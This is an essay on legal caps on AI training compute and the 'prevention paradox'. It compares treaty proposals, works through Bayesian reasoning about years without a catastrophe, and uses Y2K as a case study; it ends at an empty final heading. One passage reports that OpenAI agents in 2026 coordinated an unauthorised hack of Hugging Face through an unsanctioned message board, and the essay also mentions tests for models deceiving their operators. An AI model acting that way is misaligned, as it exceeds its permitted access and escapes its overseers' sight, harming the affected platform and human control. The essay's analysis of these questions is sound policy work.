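# The prevention paradox and political pressure to raise a successful AI compute cap

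## What is an AI compute cap, and what is the prevention paradox?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The cap applies to computation because models tend to become more capable as more of it goes into their training, a pattern AI developers have observed for years. Advocates of a cap fear that increasing computation will eventually produce a model that could help its users build a biological weapon, or one that could escape human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, that experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen, though some think it could lead to human extinction.

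If the fears are right and the cap holds, the feared disaster doesn't happen. Governments would then face a continuing cost with no disaster to weigh against it, and sooner or later somebody would propose raising the cap. This predicament is popularly called the prevention paradox, because prevention that works makes the danger look exaggerated.

### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The totals have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten, which makes big differences look small. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

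DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the estimate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A single processor performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 127 years to do that many. Ten thousand such processors running without pause would need less than five days. The total is the same in both cases, and a cap on training compute limits that total rather than the speed, which is written FLOP/s.

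Compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure before a model exists. Training at the largest scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors can find and count them. But the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review would therefore add other measures, such as the size of the model, the quality of its training data or its expected abilities. However, no standard method exists for measuring data quality, and abilities are hard to predict. Compute also becomes a less accurate measure over time, since better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

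### Caps, reporting thresholds and the proposed figures

Caps and reporting thresholds are easy to confuse because both are written into law as a number of FLOP. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator, but can still legally train the model. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is classed as a model "with systemic risk", and its developer takes on further obligations. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements at 10^26 FLOP. A developer could have complied with both and still trained a model of any size.

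Most proposals for a real cap ban training runs above one compute threshold and supervise those in a range below it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed starting with the same ceiling and regulating runs from 10^21 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation sets its unconditional ban somewhat higher and reserves a wide range below it for a single joint international laboratory.

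*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four, including Scher's, specified a compute threshold. The other three are a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and several co-authors.

| Proposal | Year | Training banned above | Supervision below the ban | Ceiling relative to DeepSeek-R1 |
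|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 | 0.25 times |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring from 10^22 | 0.25 times |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 2.5 times |
| Bilge, treaty blueprint | 2023 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Joint laboratory only, from 10^23 | About 6 times |
| Miotti and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* | 2025 edition | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | 250 times |
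| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | 250 times |

The proposed ceilings span a factor of a thousand, with Miotti's two proposals at opposite ends of the range. Under the lowest, DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal, at four times the limit. Under the highest, a developer could train a model with 250 times DeepSeek-R1's compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties in EU law, a licence requirement in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's scheme, and a prohibition in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Readers who see a FLOP number in a news report about "AI limits" therefore learn little from it unless they also know what happens above that number.

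Two drafts with the same ceiling can still differ a good deal in what they cover. Scher and colleagues would stop new training above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep using existing models. Miotti's draft obliges states to prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the ceiling, which on the estimate above would include DeepSeek-R1. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Scher and colleagues' cost estimates for their thresholds assume chips working with 8-bit numbers. Proposals also differ on which phases of a model's life to count. Some researchers would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, while others would add later tuning and even the computation used to run the finished model. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for tuning.

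Two of the proposals also limit computing speed: *A Narrow Path* to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre's to 10^20 FLOP/s. A run would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower limit and about four months at the higher, so the speed limit can constrain a run well before the limit on total compute does.

No international cap on training compute appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The agreements that governments and companies reached that autumn cover other matters. The six companies that met US officials about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have promised to hire external auditors and to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in any military decision that uses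 AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this did not affect competition between the two countries, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. AI companies that joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" agreed to some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, but BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed.

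None of these reports mentions a ceiling on training. The limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November would apply to what a model can do, not the compute used to train it, and neither man named a figure (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*; Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Since there is no cap to observe, any account of how one would fare over the years has to rest on logic, on what happened to other precautions, and on the wording of draft treaties.

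### What a successful cap would be

A successful cap is one that developers obey and that prevents a catastrophe larger training runs would have caused. Even if every developer obeys a cap, it may fail because its ceiling lies above the point where the danger starts, or it may have been unnecessary because the larger models would have done no great harm.

Outsiders can check compliance with a compute cap up to a point. Scher and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Finding people who break such a limit is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most undisguised facilities of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment.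 Below that size, a data centre starts to resemble an ordinary commercial building, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Even a site with tens of thousands of chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether the cap prevented anything is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the larger models had been built, which no inspector can observe. The record would show no catastrophe whether the cap had averted one or had only held back harmless models.

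The level of the cap would need revisiting because whoever set it was guessing. Scher and colleagues say that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They deliberately chose a low number because, they argue, a ceiling set too high could do immense damage. That is a reasonable way to choose under ignorance, but it gives the first cap a safety margin of unknown size, and critics can fairly point this out from the first day. The drafts allow the threshold to be changed later in either direction. Evidence might emerge that danger begins at a lower level than the drafters thought. Or researchers might learn to build larger models safely, in which case the cap should be raised to avoid losing much of the benefit of those models. Scher and colleagues themselves list forgone benefits and losses to industry and financial markets among the downsides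 of their proposal.

So a move to raise a cap is no proof by itself that anyone has forgotten the danger. It depends on the reason.

### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The phrase has an older and quite different meaning in medicine. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described how most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose that 1,000 people run a ten per cent risk of some illness and 99,000 run a one per cent risk. The high-risk group will produce about 100 cases and everybody else about 990. Similarly, the risk of Down syndrome rises with the mother's age, yet in populations where most women have children young, younger mothers bear most of the children with the condition. A small improvement across the large group can therefore prevent more harm than a big improvement in the small one. For instance, getting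 many risky drinkers to cut down a little may do more for society than treating the far fewer who are dependent on alcohol.

Rose's paradox has nothing to do with people doubting a danger because they escaped it. That popular sense spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people questioned the restrictions on the ground that the predicted wave of infections had not come. By Rose's definition the label is a mistake, and there are more exact terms for what people mean by it:

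- The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger minor, and the preparations for it needless, because those preparations kept the damage small.
- A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act in a way that stops it from coming true.
- The "prophet's paradox", a phrase of the economist Alex Tabarrok, concerns the person who gave the warning, who looks foolish precisely because others listened.

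These three terms describe different parts of one sequence. A warning leads to action, the action prevents the harm, and observers then misjudge the danger or the person who warned of it. A self-defeating prophecy requires only the first two steps, while the other two terms also require the misjudgment.

The popular sense of "prevention paradox" is the one that matters for a compute cap. Advocates of a cap fear a single worldwide catastrophe, so there is no set of cases to divide between high-risk and low-risk groups the way Rose did. The popular sense assumes that the danger was real and that the measure removed it. A politician who says after ten years without a catastrophe that the threat from large AI models was overblown may be falling into the paradox or may be correct, and those ten years would look the same in either case.

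Governments could raise a cap for many reasons. Safety research might have progressed enough to justify a higher limit, a rival might have broken the agreement, or the companies that bear the cost might have lobbied successfully. The prevention paradox concerns the narrower question of whether governments will raise a successful cap because people treat the calm it produces as an argument against it.

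## What do years without a catastrophe prove about the cap?

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against a danger only to the extent that the danger, if real, would have made such years less likely. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the evidence doesn't change how probable they are relative to each other.

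### Ten quiet years in numbers

Suppose that on the day a cap takes effect, an official thinks danger is equally likely to begin just above the cap or nowhere near it. In the first case, uncapped training would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and in the second it would carry none. These probabilities, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

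Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. An observer who forgets about the cap reasons as if developers had been training whatever they liked. At a 10% yearly risk, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With no danger nearby, the chance is 1. So the forgetful observer's probability that danger begins just above the cap falls from 50% to about 26%:

(0.5 × 0.35) ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

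If the cap stopped every dangerous run, ten quiet years were certain in either case. An observer who accounts for the cap therefore replaces the 0.35 in the formula with 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

Perfect compliance is a strong assumption. Suppose secret runs produced a tenth of the uncapped hazard, or 1% a year. If danger begins just above the cap, the chance of ten quiet years is then 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Those ten years should therefore lower the observer's estimate that danger begins there only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. The table shows this probability after quiet periods of different lengths, starting from 50%.

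| Quiet years | Observer forgets the cap (10% a year) | Half the hazard leaks through (5%) | A tenth leaks through (1%) | Cap stops every dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 47% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 26% | 45% | 50% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% | 43% | 50% |

After thirty years, the forgetful observer has almost dismissed the danger, while someone who allows for a few secret runs should still put its probability at 43%. The table also implies that the more often developers break the cap, the stronger the evidence that years without a catastrophe provide against the danger. A critic who could show that developers had broken the cap hundreds of times without harm would therefore have a much better argument than one who could show only that everyone had complied and no catastrophe had occurred.

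Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that whatever compute escapes a restriction becomes more potent as training methods improve, so the risk from illegal runs probably wouldn't stay constant. Later years without a catastrophe might then be more informative than early ones, provided that somebody was making such runs.

The pattern holds for other starting estimates. Someone who saw a 10% chance of danger just above the cap on the first day should still see a 10% chance after a decade under a fully effective cap, and someone who started at 90% should still be at 90%. If both forget to account for the cap, they drop to about 4% and 76%, and each may feel that they have learned from experience.

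*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) uses an example to discuss natural disasters that also fits the two observers well. A woman fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. If she knows about the holes, her catch is little or no evidence about smaller fish. If she has no idea how big the holes are, the same catch gives her some reason to think the pond has no small fish. The observer who forgets the cap is like the woman who doesn't know how big the holes are.

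Thomas then supposes instead that somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. The size of the holes would then be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Likewise, the level of a cap would be evidence if its drafters had known where danger begins and set the cap just below that point. But drafters have to guess, so the level they choose can't help an observer decide between the two hypotheses.

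### A needless cap leaves the same record

Defenders of the cap still can't conclude from quiet years that it worked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cap is needless because no danger lies near it, a 25% chance that it is successful because danger begins just above it and developers obey it, and a 25% chance that danger begins just above it but developers secretly ignore it. After ten quiet years, these probabilities become about 60%, 30% and 10%. The third possibility has become less likely, but the first two have both risen by a fifth, so a needless cap is still twice as likely as a successful one.

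After ten years without a catastrophe, a minister who says the cap has proved itself has no better evidence than an opponent who calls it pointless. Both need other evidence. Researchers can study many precautions by comparing places that adopted them with places that didn't, but a worldwide cap leaves nowhere to compare. A cap in only some countries might not allow a comparison either, since a single dangerous model trained outside them could cause a catastrophe for everybody.

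Years without a catastrophe are not, by themselves, a reason to raise the cap. If the cap's benefits justified its drawbacks at the start, they still do in year ten, provided that neither the drawbacks nor the other evidence has changed. Ten calm years also don't justify a cap that wasn't worth adopting in the first place.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence about the models that developers were allowed to train. Suppose danger is equally likely to begin somewhere below the cap, just above it or far above it, and that dangerous models below the cap would cause a catastrophe with a 10% chance each year. Ten years without a catastrophe would cut the probability that danger begins below the cap from a third to about 15%, and raise the other two probabilities to about 43% each. This is a fair argument against lowering the cap but not for raising it, because the probability that danger begins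 just above the cap has risen.

### When nobody is left to look back

Some of the catastrophes that advocates of a cap fear would leave no survivors. Whatever the true risk of such an event, observers can therefore only find that their own species has survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made this point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* about events that could destroy the planet or the whole observable universe.

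Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) calculates how much survivors could underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of twenty planets like Earth, ten would have the eruption, and everybody would die on nine of those. That would leave eleven inhabited planets, ten with no eruption and one where people survived it. If the survivors pooled their records, they would estimate the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

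The gap widens as the event gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record. They deal mainly with natural hazards such as eruptions and asteroids, though they list AI among the human-made threats. If their argument carries over to AI, it would apply even in a world without a cap. Ten years of unrestricted training without a catastrophe would leave the probability of danger at 50% instead of lowering it to 26%, because only survivors could make the estimate.

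Thomas rejects this, arguing that survival is evidence about the risk even though nobody could have observed the alternative. He compares two ways a researcher might come to study ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have lived to 100. If the researcher went looking for centenarians on the diet, their long lives are little or no evidence for it, since the search would probably have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If the researcher instead picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all ten reached 100, that is good evidence that the diet is healthy.

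To isolate the effect of who can observe what, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from safety. She could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, but she finds that none did. She can therefore treat the Earth's history like a long series of coin tosses and estimate the chance of an eruption from how often eruptions occurred. An Earthling with the same facts should reach the same estimate. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is the Earthling and she knows she is the Martian, and neither fact is evidence about the chance of an eruption.

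Thomas attributes the factor of 5.5 to evidence that Ćirković and colleagues leave out, which is that long survival is itself a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Someone who already takes survival for granted should suspect that eruptions are more common than the record suggests, but in Thomas's model the two effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

Thomas's case looks stronger for a compute cap than for ancient eruptions. The people who introduce the cap are alive at the start and can write down their probabilities before the ten years begin, like the researcher who picks his subjects young. Still, his argument depends on a premise about how to assign probabilities when the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome, and he expects others to dispute that premise. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting risk estimates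 for the survivor effect, but its author calls the argument "extremely uncertain".

The dispute hardly matters if the cap mostly holds. If a tenth of the hazard remains under the cap, Thomas's reasoning gives 47% after ten years, and ignoring survival gives 50%. Without a cap, the difference is much larger, at 26% and 50%. The problem is also smaller if the catastrophe would leave many survivors, as an attack with a biological weapon might, because they would have a record of it.

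*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short parable, applies the survivor effect to the choice of policy. One civilisation spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids, while another ignores them. The second will consider its policy a success for as long as it survives, and the parable concludes that we should distrust the apparent success of neglect. On Thomas's view, the second civilisation's long survival would still be some evidence that asteroids seldom hit. The first civilisation can count the asteroids it deflects, but a government enforcing a compute cap has nothing comparable to count.

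### Evidence that can accumulate under a cap

Better evidence has to come from work that the cap permits. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safe development requires progress in making powerful AI safe and the ability to track and forecast its risks, as well as restraint of AI capabilities. A cap provides only the restraint. Research on safety and risk can continue under a cap, and its results can favour one hypothesis over another, which years without a catastrophe cannot do.

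Suppose researchers test models below the cap for warning signs, such as attempts to deceive the people running them. Say the tests have a 60% chance of finding serious signs if danger begins just above the cap, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Finding such signs would raise the probability of danger just above the cap from 50% to 67%, and finding none would lower it to 36%. Finding none is evidence here because the tests would be more likely to find signs if the danger were real. A treaty could require such tests before any increase in the cap.

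Incidents in ordinary use are another source of evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that lasted several days. They used a message board that nobody had authorised, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the research group METR. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI for the investigation.

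Such an incident is direct evidence about the models involved. How much it reveals about larger ones depends on its cause, and observers could also take it as reassurance, since nothing worse followed. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether the misbehaviour in such cases goes back to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a flaw in one training run taught the agents to misbehave, the developer may be able to correct it, and the incident is weaker evidence against larger models. If the behaviour appeared abruptly as models grew, then good behaviour by models below the cap is a poor guide to how larger ones would behave. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks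 or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Researchers could also look for trends. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, they might train models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and measure changes in dangerous abilities. A steady increase would be a warning about models above the ceiling, while a plateau would be mildly reassuring. But the researchers would have to extrapolate past the largest model they could legally train, and a sudden jump there would make the forecast wrong.

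A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but it confines researchers to weaker models, whose behaviour may reveal less about the dangerous ones. Researchers could still study existing models above the cap under Scher and colleagues' plan, which leaves them in use, but not under Miotti's draft, which bans them.

Safety research can justify raising the cap even to someone who is still 90% sure that, with present methods, danger begins just above it. But Carlsmith warns that an international agreement is harder to design if it must do more than halt progress, such as allow safety research to continue and approve further steps. Governments that choose the simplest kind of cap may therefore learn the least about when to change it.

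Each illegal training run that inspectors uncover also helps them estimate how much of the hazard the cap fails to prevent, and so how much weight to give the years without a catastrophe. If the run produced a finished model that researchers can examine under secure conditions, they can study a new model from above the cap, which legal research cannot produce. Finding it harmless could weaken the case for the cap more than ten years without a catastrophe would, although one harmless model just above the cap would be weak evidence about a model trained with a hundred times as much compute.

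## Was the Year 2000 computer problem a disaster averted or a false alarm?

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in how many computers stored dates. Engineers warned that it could make systems fail worldwide on 1 January 2000. The Clinton administration said that preparing the United States for it was probably "the single largest technology management challenge in history" (Michigan Public, 2024). Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault, and very little went wrong on the day. People still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster. Y2K left far more evidence on that question than a compute cap would, because engineers could test unrepaired machines and some countries did much less to prepare than others.

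### How two missing digits break a calculation

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive computer memory by leaving out the first two digits of the year, so that 1968 became 68. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that these programmers expected newer systems to replace theirs before the missing digits could cause problems. Many of the old programs were still running in the 1990s, and newer ones often kept the two-digit format for compatibility.

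Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated the ages of employees' children because the state required a subsidy for families. In January 2000, the calculation for a child born in 1995 should have been 2000 − 1995 = 5, but the software used two-digit years and got 00 − 95 = −95. It apparently ignored the minus sign, treated the child as 95 years old and denied the parents their subsidy. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, described the case in his 2017 lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*

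Comparisons between dates could fail too. A bank card that expired in 2000 carried the year 00, so a card reader might reject it as a century out of date. Unlike ordinary software errors, this one could affect a great many unrelated systems at the same moment. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, factory machines and power stations, which are harder to inspect and repair than an accounting program.

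The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every program and file that shared the dates. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Under that rule the problem would return in 2020, which the program would read as 1920.

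### What the repairs cost

Nobody kept accounts for the whole effort. The Senate committee gathered several estimates for its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and businesses | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
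| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, estimated that private organisations worldwide spent $200 billion. Martyn Thomas warns that the global figures rest on little evidence. Some of the money went on new systems that companies would have needed a few years later anyway. But Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores in the US Pacific Northwest, spent $10 million on new registers and other equipment, and blamed unexpected Y2K costs and slow sales when it filed for bankruptcy protection.

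### What tests found and what still broke

Engineers could test an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in mid-1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have made its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles inoperable. BP Exploration told its consultants that a single error they had found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme. Martyn Thomas, who collected these cases, says engineers corrected thousands of other faults.

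Serious faults were much rarer in industrial equipment than people had feared. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those would have had trouble in 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The International Y2K Cooperation Center noted that "failure" often meant that a machine kept working but gave its operators incorrect information.

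Hundreds of faults still appeared in January 2000, most of them trivial. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly keeping a film for a hundred years. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

A Year 2000 failure in Britain did lasting harm. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate patients' dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

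Some of the more alarming reports are doubtful. Martyn Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate committee listed faults at nuclear plants in all four countries but no shutdowns, and the largest effect it recorded was a 45% cut in power generation in Ukraine. The committee could not verify every incident on its list.

### Did the repairs prevent serious harm?

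Martyn Thomas argues that repairs averted a disaster. Large companies prioritised the systems that supply chains depended on, so failures did not spread from one organisation to another. He concedes that systems were less tightly connected than people had feared, and that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to win business.

The Senate committee also judged the effort justified and the spending necessary, because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the consequences of doing nothing were too dire to risk. That reasoning supports the decision given the information available at the time, but it does not show how much of the money turned out to be needed.

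The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the repair effort was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems. But he thinks organisations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that must never stop, such as an aircraft's navigation. For the rest, he thinks they should have chosen to "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it, as people do with most software bugs.

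Quiggin also argues that the evidence against a disaster was decisive by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, his best estimate was that none would fail in 2000, even without further repairs. However, organisations had already been repairing their systems for years, so the calm of 1999 partly reflected the precautions, just as a quiet period under a compute cap might partly reflect the cap. Quiggin responds that some poorly prepared organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year without significant trouble.

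He also argues that leap years had never caused computer problems worth reporting, but at least one did. On 31 December 1996, control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of the year. The plant shut down at once, and its equipment was damaged.

None of these sources was neutral. Thomas had led a business that sold Y2K services, the Senate committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had publicly played down the threat in 1999. The best check on their claims is what happened to those who prepared least.

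### The countries and firms that did little

Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. That November, the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy did have some failures in January, including courthouse computers in Naples and Venice, but its problems were no worse than those of other countries. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened with few difficulties. Quiggin argues that these places should have suffered badly if the danger had been as great as officials claimed.

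Italy had done some work, though. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many automated systems each had, using telephone lines as a rough stand-in for computers. It concluded that the real differences were much smaller than they appeared. The United States spent about $195 per line in 1999 and Italy about $97.

But those figures cover a single year. International Data Corporation's estimate for the whole American effort, $134 billion, comes to nearly $780 per line. Italy started late, so most of its spending probably fell in 1999, and the true gap was probably much wider than two to one. Bulgaria is a harder case for defenders of the spending. It spent $2 on the adjusted measure, compared with $318 in Sweden, and the only Bulgarian fault the Senate committee listed was that some internet servers became unavailable.

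One reply is that such countries depended less on computers. The Senate committee pointed out that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets and more interconnected systems than most countries. Lower dependence may explain much of why Bulgaria fared well, but it is a weak explanation for Italy, where computers were widely used. Quiggin adds that less advanced countries with many old mainframes should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to contain the fault.

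A better reply is that late starters benefited from repairs that others had paid for. When a software company corrected its product, customers in every country received the correction. Engineers also built tools that found faulty dates automatically, and the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents. Late starters could skip testing classes of equipment that others had found harmless. If everybody had waited, nobody would have built the tools or done the tests.

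Quiggin objects that shared repairs do not fit with officials' insistence on checking vast numbers of individual devices, and he asks why Australia did not copy Italy and save its money. His objection is strong for device checks but weaker for commercial software, where one repair could work for thousands of users. Waiting was probably sensible for many countries, as long as somebody else made the repairs first.

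Failures abroad may also have gone unreported. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, told the Senate that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News. Officials in 32 countries reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of those countries. Others had put off the problem by setting their computers' clocks back, or had extra staff ready to run services by hand. Still, no country could have hidden a nationwide blackout or a banking collapse, so any unreported failures must have been smaller.

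Small firms provide the clearest support for fixing systems only after they fail. Surveys suggested that about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures, and the Senate committee listed a figure of more than 15% for small businesses in France. Over 70% of companies surveyed in the United States had experienced Y2K faults before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. Faults were therefore common, and firms mostly repaired them quickly.

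That approach depends on somebody noticing the failure. People notice within minutes when a cash register stops working, whereas the British laboratory system kept producing results that were plausible but wrong. The harm from waiting also depends on how many people a system serves. A commenter on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, who had worked on laboratory software in the 1990s, reported finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. The samples were perishable, so even a short stoppage could have ruined tests and left a backlog.

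The repairs to large financial, medical and administrative systems therefore probably prevented serious disruption, though not the collapse of society that some had predicted. Much of the work on ordinary devices and small firms' computers probably achieved little. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Quiggin agrees that it was important to fix systems such as satellite navigation. No government properly compared the costs with the benefits, and Australia's official account of an effort costing an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long, so it is unknown how much of the money went to useful repairs.

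### From necessary precaution to hoax

Few Americans expected major problems when Gallup polled them in November 1999. Shortly before New Year's Eve, Gallup found that 59% considered the warnings about the bug a "necessary precaution".

Just after the new year, most people still credited the repairs. In a survey that CBS News reported in *Poll: Americans OK With Y2K*, 63% attributed the lack of problems to the time and effort spent fixing them, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. Only 1% had experienced any trouble themselves.

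Opinion had shifted by January 2024, when YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about the episode. Even among those who said Y2K had worried them at the time, only 25% thought the problem had been effectively managed, compared with 9% of the unworried. Both groups were much more likely to call it an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources. The size of the shift is uncertain because the two polls offered different answer choices, and many of the adults questioned in 2024 had been children in 1999 or not yet born. Someone could also believe both that the repairs worked and that they cost too much.

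The story that Y2K was a hoax began within a week of the rollover. In his *Rankin On Thursday* column of 6 January 2000, Keith Rankin described people who claimed that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented the scare for profit. By February, second-guessing by outsiders had become the main issue facing national Y2K coordinators, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

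People then used the story in other arguments. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that self-described climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the preparations, but began citing Y2K regularly as soon as the date had passed quietly. Quiggin was himself a Y2K sceptic, so he had no motive to protect the programme's reputation. Martyn Thomas complains that people cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about the climate.

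Opinion seems to have shifted without much new evidence. *A precautionary tale*, a 2002 article in the journal *Futures*, remarked on how little people had discussed whether the spending was justified. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin found that hardly anyone involved had changed their mind and that the public was confused.

### What carries over to a compute cap

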